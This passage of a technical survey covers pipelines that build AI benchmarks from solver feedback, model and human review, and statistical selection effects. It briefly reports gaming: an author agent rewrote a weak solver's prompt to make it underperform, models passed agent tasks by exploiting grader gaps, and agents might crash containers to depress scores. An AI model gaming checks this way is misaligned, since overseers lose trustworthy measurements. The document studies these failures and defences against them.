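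*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that models could pass 323 of 1,968 agent tasks (16%) without doing the work. In the paper's repair method, one model looks for a gap in the grader, a second closes it, and a third solves the task as intended to confirm that the grader still accepts correct work. The cycle repeats until the first model finds no more gaps or the budget runs out.

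## Using solver attempts to set the difficulty

Once the tasks run and the grader works, the solvers attempt the tasks, and the author agent applies a rule to their scores to decide what to keep and what to change. A rule that selects only for low scores favours broken tasks, as in the gauge example, so every pipeline here adds another condition. That condition affects how hard the finished benchmark can be and who has to vouch for its answers.

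### Weighing difficulty against other aims

*AutoBencher*, the 2024 system, treats benchmark construction as an optimisation problem. A language model (GPT-4) proposes short descriptions of question sets, such as the timeline of a particular war, and writes questions for each. The program then picks the description c with the highest value of

J(c) = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability,

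where c must be salient, meaning important enough to test. For knowledge questions, a topic was salient if its Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views. The other terms come from the accuracies of a group of models:

- Difficulty is 1 minus the accuracy of the best model.
- Separability is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean.
- Novelty is 1 minus the correlation between two rankings of the models, one by their actual accuracy and one by the accuracy that older benchmarks predict for them.

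The published weights are β₁ = 1 for difficulty and β₂ = 10 for separability. Suppose three models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one set. The difficulty is 0.1 and the separability 0.2, so these two terms add 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.1 to the total. If all three models score 0.3 on another set, the difficulty is 0.7 and the separability 0, so the terms add only 0.7, and the weights favour the first set because it separates the models.

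Real models were much closer together than this. On AutoBencher's history questions the separability was 0.042 and the difficulty 0.44, which gives 0.42 + 0.44 = 0.86. If every answer in the key were wrong and every model scored zero, the same two terms would add up to 1.0, so the objective can't be relied on to exclude broken questions. To exclude them, AutoBencher depends on privileged information, which the question writer has and the solvers don't. The writer takes its answers from a Wikipedia article or computes them with Python, so it can also set questions that it couldn't answer unaided. Crowdworkers who checked the questions found errors in about 5% of them.

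Solver results also guide the search for topics. In each of eight rounds, the writer sees the earlier topic descriptions with one model's accuracy on each, then proposes five new ones. On history, the difficulty was 0.44 with this feedback and 0.26 without it. Novelty and separability are considered only at the end, because computing them requires running every model. A whole run cost about $15, and the resulting sets were on average 22% more difficult than human-made ones.

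### Requiring a strong solver to succeed

AutoBencher's feedback is about whole topics, whereas Autodata, by Kulikov and colleagues, uses a rule to accept or reject each question. For its computer science questions, an author agent (Kimi-K2.6) reads a research paper and writes a question with some context, a reference answer and weighted grading criteria. After a check for leaked answers, a weak solver (Qwen3.5-4B) and a strong one about a hundred times larger (Qwen3.5-397B) each attempt the question three times. Both get the context but not the paper. The pipeline accepts the question only if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages under 0.5, and the gap between them is at least 0.20.

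Here is the rule applied to three invented candidates:

| Strong | Weak | Strong at least 0.65? | Weak under 0.50? | Gap at least 0.20? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 | Yes | No | No (0.15) | Rejected |
| 0.66 | 0.48 | Yes | Yes | No (0.18) | Rejected |
| 0.78 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes | Yes (0.33) | Accepted |

In practice the pipeline would reject the first candidate before grading the strong solver, because it checks the weak solver first to save compute. The second candidate shows when the gap condition matters. This condition can only change the outcome if the strong solver scores below 0.70 and the weak one scores above 0.45, because otherwise the first two conditions already guarantee a gap of 0.20.

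The prompts in the paper's appendix give looser limits. The weak solver may score up to 0.65, and the strong one must score at least 0.60 and less than 0.95. The minimum gap is the same, and under these limits it becomes the main constraint. Even so, only the last of the three candidates could pass.

After a rejection, the agent reports whether the question was too easy, too hard for the strong solver, or faulty, and asks for a new question from a different angle. The first question was usually broad and about the paper's main idea, so the small model could answer it plausibly from general knowledge. Later questions covered particular steps of an algorithm, or what happened when the researchers removed one component.

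Kulikov and colleagues compared the accepted questions with questions from plain prompting, where the model writes a question once and never sees solver results. They did this for computer science and for law:

| | Computer science, plain prompting | Computer science, with the loop | Law, plain prompting | Law, with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's average | 0.677 | 0.458 | 0.159 | 0.283 |
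| Strong solver's average | 0.696 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap as reported | 0.019 | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.415 |
| Rounds per accepted question | 1 | 6.59 | 1 | 4.98 |

In computer science, plain prompting produced questions on which a model with 4 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 397 billion. The loop's questions were harder for the small model and slightly easier for the large one. Part of this change follows from the acceptance rule, which rejects any question on which the small model averages 0.5 or more over three attempts. Some questions could also have passed because the small model was unlucky in those attempts. However, when it attempted 100 accepted questions again, it averaged only 0.366, so luck doesn't explain the low scores.

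The loop produced 2,800 accepted questions from more than 10,000 papers, and a final quality check reduced these to 1,300, or roughly one usable question for every eight papers. Of 880 failed rounds analyzed, 80% failed because the question was too easy and 13% because the strong solver couldn't answer reliably.

A gap between two models' scores also doesn't show why one did better. Kulikov and colleagues found that some questions depended too much on specific experimental numbers in the paper and didn't test reasoning that would apply elsewhere. A large model may also have memorised more of the literature than a small one, which would produce a gap even if both reasoned equally well. In some runs the agent cheated by rewriting the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. The researchers then restricted what the agent could change.

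They also had a model improve the pipeline's own instructions. It made 233 attempts, and they kept a change only if it raised the share of questions that separated the two solvers on papers set aside for validation. That share rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One successful change removed grading criteria that subtract marks for errors, because these had often penalised good answers from the strong solver. Another required questions that nobody could answer without reading the paper. This stops the small model from scoring with generic answers, but it could also produce more of the questions about incidental numbers.

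### Making questions easier

The legal questions, by contrast, started out too hard for the weak solver. The agent took a principle from a court opinion or similar document, invented a new client it would apply to, and wrote the question as that client might ask it. With plain prompting, the weak solver averaged 0.159, and many of its attempts scored zero. Most of these questions would have passed the thresholds from the computer science experiment.

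As benchmark questions they would have been useful, since they separated the two models widely. But Kulikov and colleagues wanted to train the small model on them, using a method called GRPO. In GRPO, a model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage of

(score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer scores zero, none scores above the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

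The researchers therefore dropped the fixed thresholds and had a quality reviewer, also a model, read five weak attempts and three strong ones before deciding whether to accept a question. If the weak solver failed only because it didn't know a particular statute, the reviewer could ask for a question that the solver could at least begin to reason about. The researchers instructed the agent not to raise scores by loosening the grading criteria. The accepted questions were shorter, about 900 characters compared with 1,600, and more often required the solver to apply a rule than to recall one. The weak solver's average rose to 0.283 and its scores varied more from one attempt to the next, while the strong solver's average hardly changed. The gap between the two averages therefore narrowed, so a selection rule that maximised it would have kept the original questions.

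Training on the loop's questions worked better in both subjects than training on the same number of questions from plain prompting. On the harder computer science test set, the small model scored 0.366 before training, 0.500 after training on the plain questions and 0.632 after training on the loop's questions. That test set came from the same pipeline, which favours the loop. The legal result is stronger evidence because its test, PRBench-Legal, came from outside the pipeline. With GPT-5 as the grader, the corresponding scores were 0.280, 0.377 and 0.441, and the untrained large model scored 0.404. In a third experiment, on mathematics and physics, the gain on an outside test was only about one percentage point.

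How much to ease a benchmark's questions depends on which models people want to compare. Questions on which a small model always scores zero can't show whether its successor has improved, even if they work well for larger models.

### Averaging over several models

With only one weak and one strong solver, the accepted questions may reflect the peculiarities of those two models. *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) draws on a pool of six models to update an existing benchmark, replacing each question with a harder one that should test the same ability. GPT-4o describes the ability, writes five new versions of the question and checks their answers. Three models drawn at random from the pool attempt each valid version. The system averages their loss, which measures how far a model is from giving the right answer, and shows GPT-4o the three versions with the highest average as examples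 for the next round. After three rounds, it keeps the version with the highest average loss.

Suppose three models have losses of 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1 on one version of a question, and 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 on another. The averages are 1.1 and 1.3, so the system selects the second version, which is moderately hard for all three models. But if the first model's loss on the first version were 4.0 instead of 3.0, that version's average would be 1.43, and the system would select it even though it is hard for only one model.

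The best model's error rate on the original questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 9.9%. It rose to 36.3% when one model supplied the feedback for each question and to 41.4% when three did. Separability, which measures how well the questions distinguish between models, was slightly lower on the harder set, falling from 15.2 to 12.2 points. Liu and colleagues also report an improvement in fairness, their term for how evenly the failures are spread across the models. But under their formulas, fairness on this benchmark is exactly 100 minus separability, so no revision could improve both. All six models helped to choose the questions, so the results don't show how hard the new set is for any other model.

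Three annotators checked 100 of the new mathematics questions and judged 96 to be correct. Liu and colleagues describe one faulty example, a rewritten problem that asked for a comparison of speed and distance but left out the time limit, which made it unsolvable. More solvers don't help with this kind of fault, because a question with missing information is hard for every model, and a rule that picks the questions with the highest average loss will tend to pick it over a sound one.

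### Keeping the hardest version that passed review

AutoBenchmark, the pipeline of Li and colleagues, searches for benchmark versions with low scores but lets quality reviewers veto a version. A version is eligible if it passed all five quality reviews and has complete solver results for every task. The agent starts each revision from the earlier eligible version with the lowest average score for Muse Spark 1.1, using the later version if there is a tie. If no version is eligible, the agent starts from the latest one with complete solver results and has to repair it. The pipeline chooses the final benchmark by the same rule, except that it can't select a version that failed any review.

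For example, in the run that produced Rebuttal Bench from detailed direction, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed the feasibility review. The agent therefore based the sixth version on the third, which had the lowest score among the accepted versions. Without the veto, it would have built the sixth version on tasks that may have been impossible. The eighth version reached 43.5 and passed every review.

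In the run where the agent chose its own subject, the solver scores were almost no use to it at first, because Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions. The reviews did show progress. The first version failed all five, the third failed two, and the fourth was the first to pass them all.

The rule uses only Muse Spark's score. The weaker in-loop solver, Muse Glimmer, also attempts every task, and the author agent can read its results, but the checkpoint doesn't depend on the gap between their scores. On the selected version of Rebuttal Bench, Muse Glimmer scored higher than Muse Spark, 51.2 to 43.5. With ten tasks and one attempt at each, this difference is less than the value of a single task and may be chance. With Muse Spark as the strong solver, a question with these scores would fail all three of Autodata's computer science conditions, because the strong solver scores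 below 0.65, the weak one scores above 0.5 and the gap is negative.

### Why a crashed run isn't a wrong answer

All of these rules assume that a low score reflects what the solver did. But a solver can return no answer because a server failed or its container stopped. If the pipeline records this as a zero, the task looks harder than it is.

With so few attempts, one crash can change the decision. Suppose the weak solver in Autodata scores 0.70 on each of two attempts and crashes on the third. Counting the crash as zero gives an average of 0.47. If the strong solver averages 0.72, the gap appears to be 0.25 and the question passes all three conditions, although the two models perform almost equally well. A crash by the strong solver shrinks the gap and can eliminate a good question.

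In AutoBenchmark, each of the ten tasks counts for up to ten points. If a run crashed on a task that Muse Spark would have solved perfectly, a true score of 50 would be recorded as 40, low enough to beat the 43.5 of the selected Rebuttal Bench version. The author agent would then build on the wrong version and could draw the wrong lesson from it. Worse, an agent could lower the scores by writing tasks that use up the container's memory.

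Li and colleagues classify server errors, container failures and missing records as infrastructure failures. Their pipeline repeats these runs and never counts them as incorrect answers. The agent's feedback also lists these failures so that the agent doesn't mistake one for a solved task. After such a failure, Autodata's computer science pipeline also repeats the attempt and leaves the question unchanged.

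A solver that spends its whole budget on a hard problem and returns nothing has failed the task, and discarding such attempts would make the hardest tasks look easier than they are. But an empty answer can also come from a broken connection. In the mathematics and physics experiment, Kulikov and colleagues' agent checks for this by asking the solver for 2 + 2. If the solver replies, the connection works and the agent counts the empty answers as failures. If it doesn't, the agent discards the results and runs the evaluation again later.

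### What a strong solver guarantees and what it rules out

In the second round of the gauge example, the maintenance log was missing and the solver scored 10%. If that solver were the strong one, Autodata's computer science rule would reject the task because 10% is below the required 65%. It would also reject the third-round task, which included the log and was fair but hard, because the solver got the same score. AutoBenchmark could keep either task on its score, so the quality reviewers would have to notice that the task without the log was impossible.

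If a strong solver reaches the expected answer on its own, that is good evidence that the task contains the necessary information and that the answer key is right. The evidence is incomplete because the strong solver may share the misconceptions of the author agent, which writes the grading criteria. A question could also be accepted with faulty criteria worth a third of the marks, since a score of 0.65 is enough to pass.

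Requiring the strong solver to do well limits how difficult the questions can be. Autodata accepts a computer science question only if the strong solver gets at least 65% of the marks, and the solver averaged 77% on the accepted questions. A benchmark made of such questions leaves that model little room to improve. This doesn't matter for comparing or training small models, but it matters a great deal for measuring the best model available, because no stronger model exists to check the tasks.

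Li and colleagues dropped the strong solver for this reason. They wanted tasks that the author agent couldn't solve, so they used the same model, Muse Spark 1.1, as author and solver. Their rule allows tasks to be harder than current models can solve. But a low score is then no evidence that the tasks are sound, so their correctness depends on the reference solution and the reviews. Muse Spark was also the reviewer in their experiment, so it had to judge whether a better agent could solve tasks that it mostly failed itself. It could at least read the reference solutions, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

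A compromise is to use the model at hand as both the weak and the strong solver. Kulikov and colleagues note that this can be done by giving the strong solver more computing time or extra information. In the gauge example, it could get a hint to check the maintenance log for changes to the gauge. With the hint, it would probably return 200 centimetres in the third round but still fail in the second, where there is no log to check. The hint must not give the size of the correction, because the solver could then succeed without the log. Success with the hint also wouldn't show that a solver could find the log entry without help, so a reviewer would still have to judge that.

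Researchers use similar loops to train models, with one model writing tasks and then learning to solve them. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote each task with a checking program, an example solution and three wrong answers. The task was kept only if the program accepted the solution and rejected the wrong answers, and training on these tasks raised the model's average success from 12.0% to 23.5%. That filter doesn't use solver scores, but *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bases the task writer's reward on them. The writer sees a source document that the solver doesn't, and gets the full reward of 1 when the solver succeeds in half of its attempts. A question that the solver never answers correctly gets about 0.04. A benchmark maker couldn't use this reward to go beyond current models, because it gives a low reward to sound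 questions that no model can answer yet. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the task writer with the difference between the solver's scores with and without a hint, which is zero if the task is impossible even with the hint or if the solver never needed it. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this training gave results 5.3 points higher on average than the best method with a fixed set of tasks.

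## Reviewing the benchmark for faults that scores do not show

AutoBenchmark has no stronger solver to confirm that its tasks are sound, so Li and colleagues have quality reviewers inspect every version after the solvers attempt it. Scores can't replace this inspection because they don't show whether a high result comes from a leaked answer or an easy construct, or whether a low one comes from a broken task or a hard one. A false citation may not affect scores at all.

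### The five quality reviews

Five separate sessions of Muse Spark 1.1 review each version, one for each criterion. The last column of the table shows how the criteria apply to faulty versions of the gauge task.

| Criterion | What the reviewer decides | A gauge benchmark that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Whether the tasks measure the ability named in the brief and the specification | The instruction gives the size of the shift, so the solver only has to subtract |
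| Correctness | Whether the files, answer keys, grading criteria and score calculation are right and leak nothing | The agent changes the date of the move but leaves 200 as the answer |
| Feasibility | Whether a stronger agent could solve the tasks with the material and resources supplied | The maintenance log is missing |
| Usefulness | Whether progress would carry over to real scientific work or give valuable evidence about the agent's ability | A solver can improve only by learning the log's odd abbreviations |
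| Overall | Whether the whole is a credible, publishable design without serious faults | Each task is sound, but all ten concern the same move of the same gauge |

Each reviewer works from its own copy of the evidence and can't read the other verdicts. The copy contains the brief, the author agent's specification and sources, the tasks, the result of the reference-solution check and the solvers' attempts. A verdict has to cite at least three places in these files and name at least one strength and one weakness. A failing verdict also lists the required fixes. The author agent has the exact wording of the criteria in advance and reads the verdicts before it revises.

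The reviewers must treat the agent's record of its sources as unproven. For every important claim, they look for support at an exact place in a saved file. The agent fails automatically if it invents a citation or attributes its own text to a publisher. The reviewers can't search the web, so a true claim without a saved source still counts against the agent. Because they use only saved files, anyone with the same files can check a verdict, but the reviewers can't find out whether a journal has since retracted a paper.

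A version has to pass all five reviews. If each reviewer wrongly failed a sound benchmark 5% of the time, independently of the others, only 77% of sound benchmarks would pass. Faults can still get through, because the reviewers look for different things. If the correctness reviewer misses a wrong answer key, the other four may never check it.

### Checking why a task changed

An author agent that reads the solvers' attempts can start adjusting its tasks to those particular attempts. From the second version on, another reviewer, the revision judge, checks for this before anything runs. It compares the new version's solver-visible files with those in the checkpoint. For each important change, it judges whether an independent author would have made it without knowing the solvers' answers or scores.

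The reason for a change to the benchmark has to come from the construct, the sources or a real ambiguity, and a saved source has to support it. Li and colleagues explicitly rule out justifying a change on the grounds that it makes an observed solver error less likely.

In the third round of the gauge example, nine of ten attempts returned 208. Suppose a reviewer calls the task unfair, and the agent adds a sentence telling solvers to correct the readings for any change in the gauge's height. That would prevent the error but also reveal the step the task is meant to test. An author working only from the construct and the river records would have no reason to add the sentence, so the revision judge should reject the change. If the station had two gauges and the instruction didn't specify which to use, such an author would want to fix that anyway, so the agent could add the gauge's name from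 the saved station record.

A simple program helps by listing numbers and long phrases that are new in the public files and also occur in the feedback. If "12 centimetres" appeared in the one successful attempt and then in the next instruction, the program would list it, and the revision judge would decide whether it mattered.

The revision judge doesn't see the grading criteria or the reference answers, so an agent could tighten its criteria in response to the solvers' answers without the judge checking that change. The correctness reviewer sees the criteria later, but only has to decide whether they are right, not why the agent changed them.

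### What the reviews caught

Li and colleagues print excerpts from three critiques. One concerns the note that gave away the answer in a rebuttal task, and another concerns the well-known training bugs that the solvers had probably memorised. The solvers scored near the maximum in both cases, so the agent could tell from the scores that the tasks were too easy, but not why. Fixing the first problem required deleting a line from a file, and fixing the second required finding different bugs.

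The third critique was that the agent had cited the chapter on confounding in a causal inference textbook but saved the home page of Harvard's school of public health instead. The hash check couldn't detect this because the agent had computed the hash from the wrong page. The reviewer told the agent to replace the source, or to remove it along with every claim and grading criterion that depended on it. Scores on tasks graded against the missing chapter could have been high or low, so they would not have revealed the error.

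The verdicts also changed which versions the pipeline built on. Without the feasibility verdict, the Rebuttal Bench version that scored 47.4 would have become the next checkpoint. In the autonomous run, the first three versions all scored 100, so only the verdicts distinguished them. The final version selected in that run passed the reviews but was still close to saturated.

It's harder to tell whether the verdicts were right. Li and colleagues don't print the verdict on the 47.4 version, and they don't report having people check a sample of verdicts. The benchmark still got harder in later versions after the rejection, but the rejected tasks may have been feasible. A high score from Claude Opus 5, a stronger agent, would have shown that those tasks could be solved, but Li and colleagues ran it only on the selected versions.

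### A printed task that doesn't match its description

The pesticide task from Graveyard Bench is a chance to check the review directly, because Li and colleagues print it in full, as task 001, with its grading criteria. As mentioned earlier, it doesn't work the way they describe the benchmark:

| | Description | Printed task |
|---|---|---|
| What the solver receives | A neutral research goal and some background, never the refuted idea | The idea of distributing lockable pesticide boxes, and the trial that tested it |
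| What it has to produce | Ten hypotheses, each with a confidence score and a mark for whether earlier research refuted it | An appraisal of the trial, a classification of the idea and a recommendation on whether to go ahead |
| How it fails | It proposes the hidden idea without marking it as refuted | It loses marks on five criteria about the trial |

None of the five criteria gives marks for proposing an idea. The correct classification is worth 1.5 of the 5.9 points, or about 25%. Most of the other marks are for quoting the trial's numbers and making arguments that the instruction has already outlined. For instance, the instruction requires the solver to explain why the comparison with usual practice lets it interpret the result as ineffective, and to identify "authority bias" in the case for the boxes.

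Two of the criteria also point to different conclusions. One requires the number of cases of another method of self-harm, which was 36 in the group with boxes and 21 in the similarly sized group without them. The other includes the absence of a switch to other methods among the reasons to reject the idea. The difference may be due to chance, and the trial may contain better evidence on the question, but a solver that read carefully and raised the difference as a concern could lose marks.

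Li and colleagues state which run their SilentTrain Bench example came from, but not which run this task came from. Graveyard Bench had two runs, one with a one-sentence direction and one with detailed direction, and each went through ten versions. The name of the task's source file, "medical_reversals_1", fits the catalogue of overturned medical practices that the researchers supplied for the detailed run. However, an agent in the one-sentence run could have found the same catalogue online.

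If the task belongs to a selected version, the construct validity reviewer accepted a task that measures a different ability from the one in the paper. The wording of the criterion may have contributed, because the reviewer compares the tasks with the brief and with a specification that the author agent writes. If the agent redefined the construct as appraising failed ideas, the tasks would match the specification even though both had drifted from what people wanted. If the task comes from a rejected version, the review may have worked, and the researchers printed an unrepresentative example.

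One task isn't enough to tell how often model reviewers miss this kind of drift. But a person can find it in a few minutes by comparing a task with the original request, preferably before reading the agent's specification, which may make the drift look reasonable.

### When the reviewer and the author are the same model

Muse Spark wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and reviewed the result, so it could have favoured its own work or missed its own mistakes.

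Researchers disagree about how much models favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including answers they had written themselves. On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human labels and with unrelated models, and finds a similar bias in most pairings of a judge with a related model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, finds no detectable preference for a judge's own model. It cites a study in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own model while nine favoured the other. It also cites a study which found that when strong judges preferred their own answers on checkable tasks, those answers were mostly right.

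Models may also favour model-written text in general, in which case a reviewer from another company wouldn't help. In another experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues removed a section from good academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write replacements. As judges, the two models chose the replacement over the human original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, and in every comparison when they used grading criteria written by a model.

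Li and colleagues reversed this result by improving the criteria. They repeatedly revised the instructions for writing criteria, using examples of expert writing. In a small test where Muse Spark judged its own sections against the human originals, its average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human text and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for its own. The same model can therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on the criteria it is given.

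Giving each of the five reviewers a separate copy of the evidence keeps them from influencing one another, but they can still all make the same mistake, which is probably the bigger problem when reviewing a benchmark. For example, if Muse Spark gets a statistical test wrong, it can put the error in the answer key, mark correct solvers wrong and then approve the key.

One remedy is to add a reviewer from another model family and measure how often both are wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used this method to find coding tasks whose hidden tests require details that the instruction never mentions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the instruction and the tests, then judged whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. The pair flagged a task only if both models considered its tests too strict. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, they caught 89%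 of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

On its own, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Claude alone did exactly as well as the two models together. But without this test, someone choosing a single reviewer could have picked GPT-6.1 Sol, the worse of the two.

The prompt also affected detection. Aggarwal and Hu's prompt defines four levels of strictness and requires the model to describe a correct solution that the tests would reject. When they replaced these instructions with a single paragraph, detection on their development tasks fell from 81% to 72%. AutoBenchmark's criteria are much broader, and Li and colleagues haven't measured how often its reviewers are wrong.

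A reviewer can also reject a faulty task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite Task Verification Bench, a test of automated auditors in which counting every flag on a faulty task as a detection overstated the auditors' success by up to 54 percentage points. In AutoBenchmark, the author agent receives the reviewer's reasons along with the verdict, so a reviewer that identifies the wrong file as faulty can lead the agent to try to repair something that already works.

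*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined 2,265 coding tasks and had to prove any fault they reported. If a model thought a test was too strict, it had to write an alternative fix and run the test to show that the test rejected it. The models examined and debated each other's evidence on 374 tasks, mostly because they disagreed or were unsure, and cleared 171 of those tasks as a result.

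Someone still has to judge whether the alternative fix is correct, but that's a narrower question than whether a task is fair. Reviewers of SilentTrain Bench could use this method because its tasks contain code. Rebuttal Bench has nothing comparable to run, so its reviewers have to rely on their scientific judgement.

### Human review in Humanity's Last Exam

Human reviewers can catch mistakes that models share, but only if they have enough time and the right expertise. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors, describes the selection process. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. Only the questions that the models failed went on to human review, about 13,000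 from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and suggested improvements, and then organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 10,000 questions, 500 of which have wrong keys, and the models fail all 500 because their answers never match those keys. If the models also fail 15% of the 9,500 sound questions, or 1,425, then 1,925 questions go on to review. Wrong keys make up 26% of these, compared with 5% of the submissions. The same thing happens when an author agent keeps whatever its solvers fail.

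It was up to the reviewers to catch these wrong keys, but the process didn't require them to check the answers fully. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question. The research company FutureHouse later found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading in light of published research. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions.

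The most extensive review is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts checked the questions, answers and explanations, and several models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689.

The 73% includes questions where only the explanation or the notation was corrected, and unsettled questions that may be sound, so it isn't the share of answers that were wrong. The corrections still had a large effect on scores. On the revised questions whose problem or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Some of this rise was to be expected, because the reviewers used disagreements between the models and the answer key to find suspicious questions. Across the full text-only set, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43%.

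The 689 unsettled questions make up over a quarter of the exam. Some needed a specialist the team didn't have, some depended on unstated assumptions, and the experts disagreed on others. More time from the same reviewers wouldn't necessarily have settled them.

Even a correction can be disputed. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words for it to accept or reject. One question was what share of drafts the main model should accept if both models are the same. The original answer was less than 100%, because small numerical differences in the hardware can make two runs of the same model disagree. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer who has run the test might still defend the original answer, so the question would have to specify whether it is about theory or practice.

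### Human screening in SWE-bench Verified

Code gives human reviewers something more concrete to check, but they still miss faults. SWE-bench is a set of coding tasks based on problems that developers reported and fixed in open-source projects. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The experts were supposed to filter out faulty tasks, including those whose tests reject valid solutions.

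OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark). The audit didn't cover the benchmark's other 362 tasks. One faulty task was based on a code change that fixed three problems. The instruction described only one, but the tests checked all three.

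Aggarwal and Hu ran their two model reviewers on all 500 tasks, and the reviewers flagged 117 (23%) for overly strict tests. One task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters a very large number. The hidden test passes only if the field returns the text "0-0-0", which isn't in the instruction. A solution that returns the submitted date, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

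The 30 best published submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% passed. For comparison, they required Claude to loosen tests that neither reviewer had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions passed. Loosening a test can therefore make failed solutions pass even when the test wasn't flagged as too strict, but the difference suggests that many of the flagged tests had rejected correct solutions.

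The later audits may have found more partly because they could start from what strong models had failed to solve. A reviewer who sees only a task and its tests has to imagine the correct solutions that the tests might reject. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues first had an agent compare the instructions, tests and reference solutions without running anything. After a human auditor reviewed the agent's findings, 161 tasks were flagged. A model then read the failed attempts of four solver set-ups and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed.

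OpenAI compared human and agent reviewers on the same benchmark. Both groups reviewed the 286 tasks, out of 731, that an automated filter had picked out. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. The gap was widest for tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and agents in 4.1%. Such tests let incomplete solutions pass, so reviewers also need to read attempts that the grader accepted.

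## Testing the finished benchmark on fresh attempts and unseen models

A benchmark can pass every review and still be easier than its score suggests. The pipeline chose it because the solvers scored poorly, but those scores may reflect bad luck or weaknesses specific to those models. Running the same solvers again helps show whether the low scores were due to chance, and testing models that weren't used to build the benchmark shows whether it is also hard for them.

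### When the lowest score is partly luck

Suppose an author agent makes ten equally hard versions of a benchmark, each with ten tasks. With enough attempts, the solver would average 60 out of 100 on each version, but it attempts each task only once. If scores on repeated attempts at the same task have a standard deviation of 30 points, the solver's average over ten tasks has a standard error of 30/√10, or about 9.5 points.

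The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest-scoring version therefore has an expected score of 60 − 1.54 × 9.5, or about 45. A pipeline that keeps this version appears to have made the benchmark 15 points harder than average, even though the agent hasn't made it any harder.

This calculation assumes normally distributed scores, independent luck and equal difficulty, and AutoBenchmark doesn't meet these assumptions exactly. A version that fails a review can't be selected, so the minimum is taken over fewer scores. With five eligible versions, the expected minimum is about 49. If the versions differ in difficulty, luck also has less influence on which one is selected. The 30 points are also an assumption, because Li and colleagues ran each solver only once per task and version, so their scores don't show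 how much results would vary between attempts.

The remedy is to run the chosen version again and report only the new score, which would average 60 in this example. Averaging the old and new scores would still give about 53. A single new run has the same standard error as the first, and averaging four new runs halves it.

New attempts at the same tasks don't show whether the same method would produce equally hard tasks next time. Testing that requires new tasks. In a large benchmark, the choice of tasks can affect scores more than chance differences between attempts. In *Benchmark Factory*, researchers at Meta ran two coding benchmarks, with 105 and 150 tasks, three times in every setting. Up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, but these changes mostly cancelled out. Differences between tasks accounted for 65% to 73% of the variation in scores, differences between graders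 for 11% to 24%, and differences between repeated runs for almost none.

A stricter selection rule also makes it less likely that a benchmark is accepted by luck. The agent in *Benchmark Factory* accepts a benchmark only if clearly stronger models beat weaker ones by at least five percentage points and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks. To estimate how often luck alone would satisfy this rule, the researchers treated one model's results at four effort settings as if they came from four models. They shuffled the results within each task, so that no "model" was really better than another, and then drew 96 tasks at random, 20,000 times. The shuffled results satisfied the rule in at most 0.22% of single draws and in at most 1.4% of cases when up to five draws were allowed. With a margin of three points instead of five, the five-draw rate rose to between 3.3% and 4.9%.

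Unlike the simulation, which draws at random, the real agent reads the failures and changes its search for tasks until the models rank in the expected order. It could succeed by finding tasks that produce this order only for the models it is testing with, and the simulation can't detect that.

### Tests that single out one model

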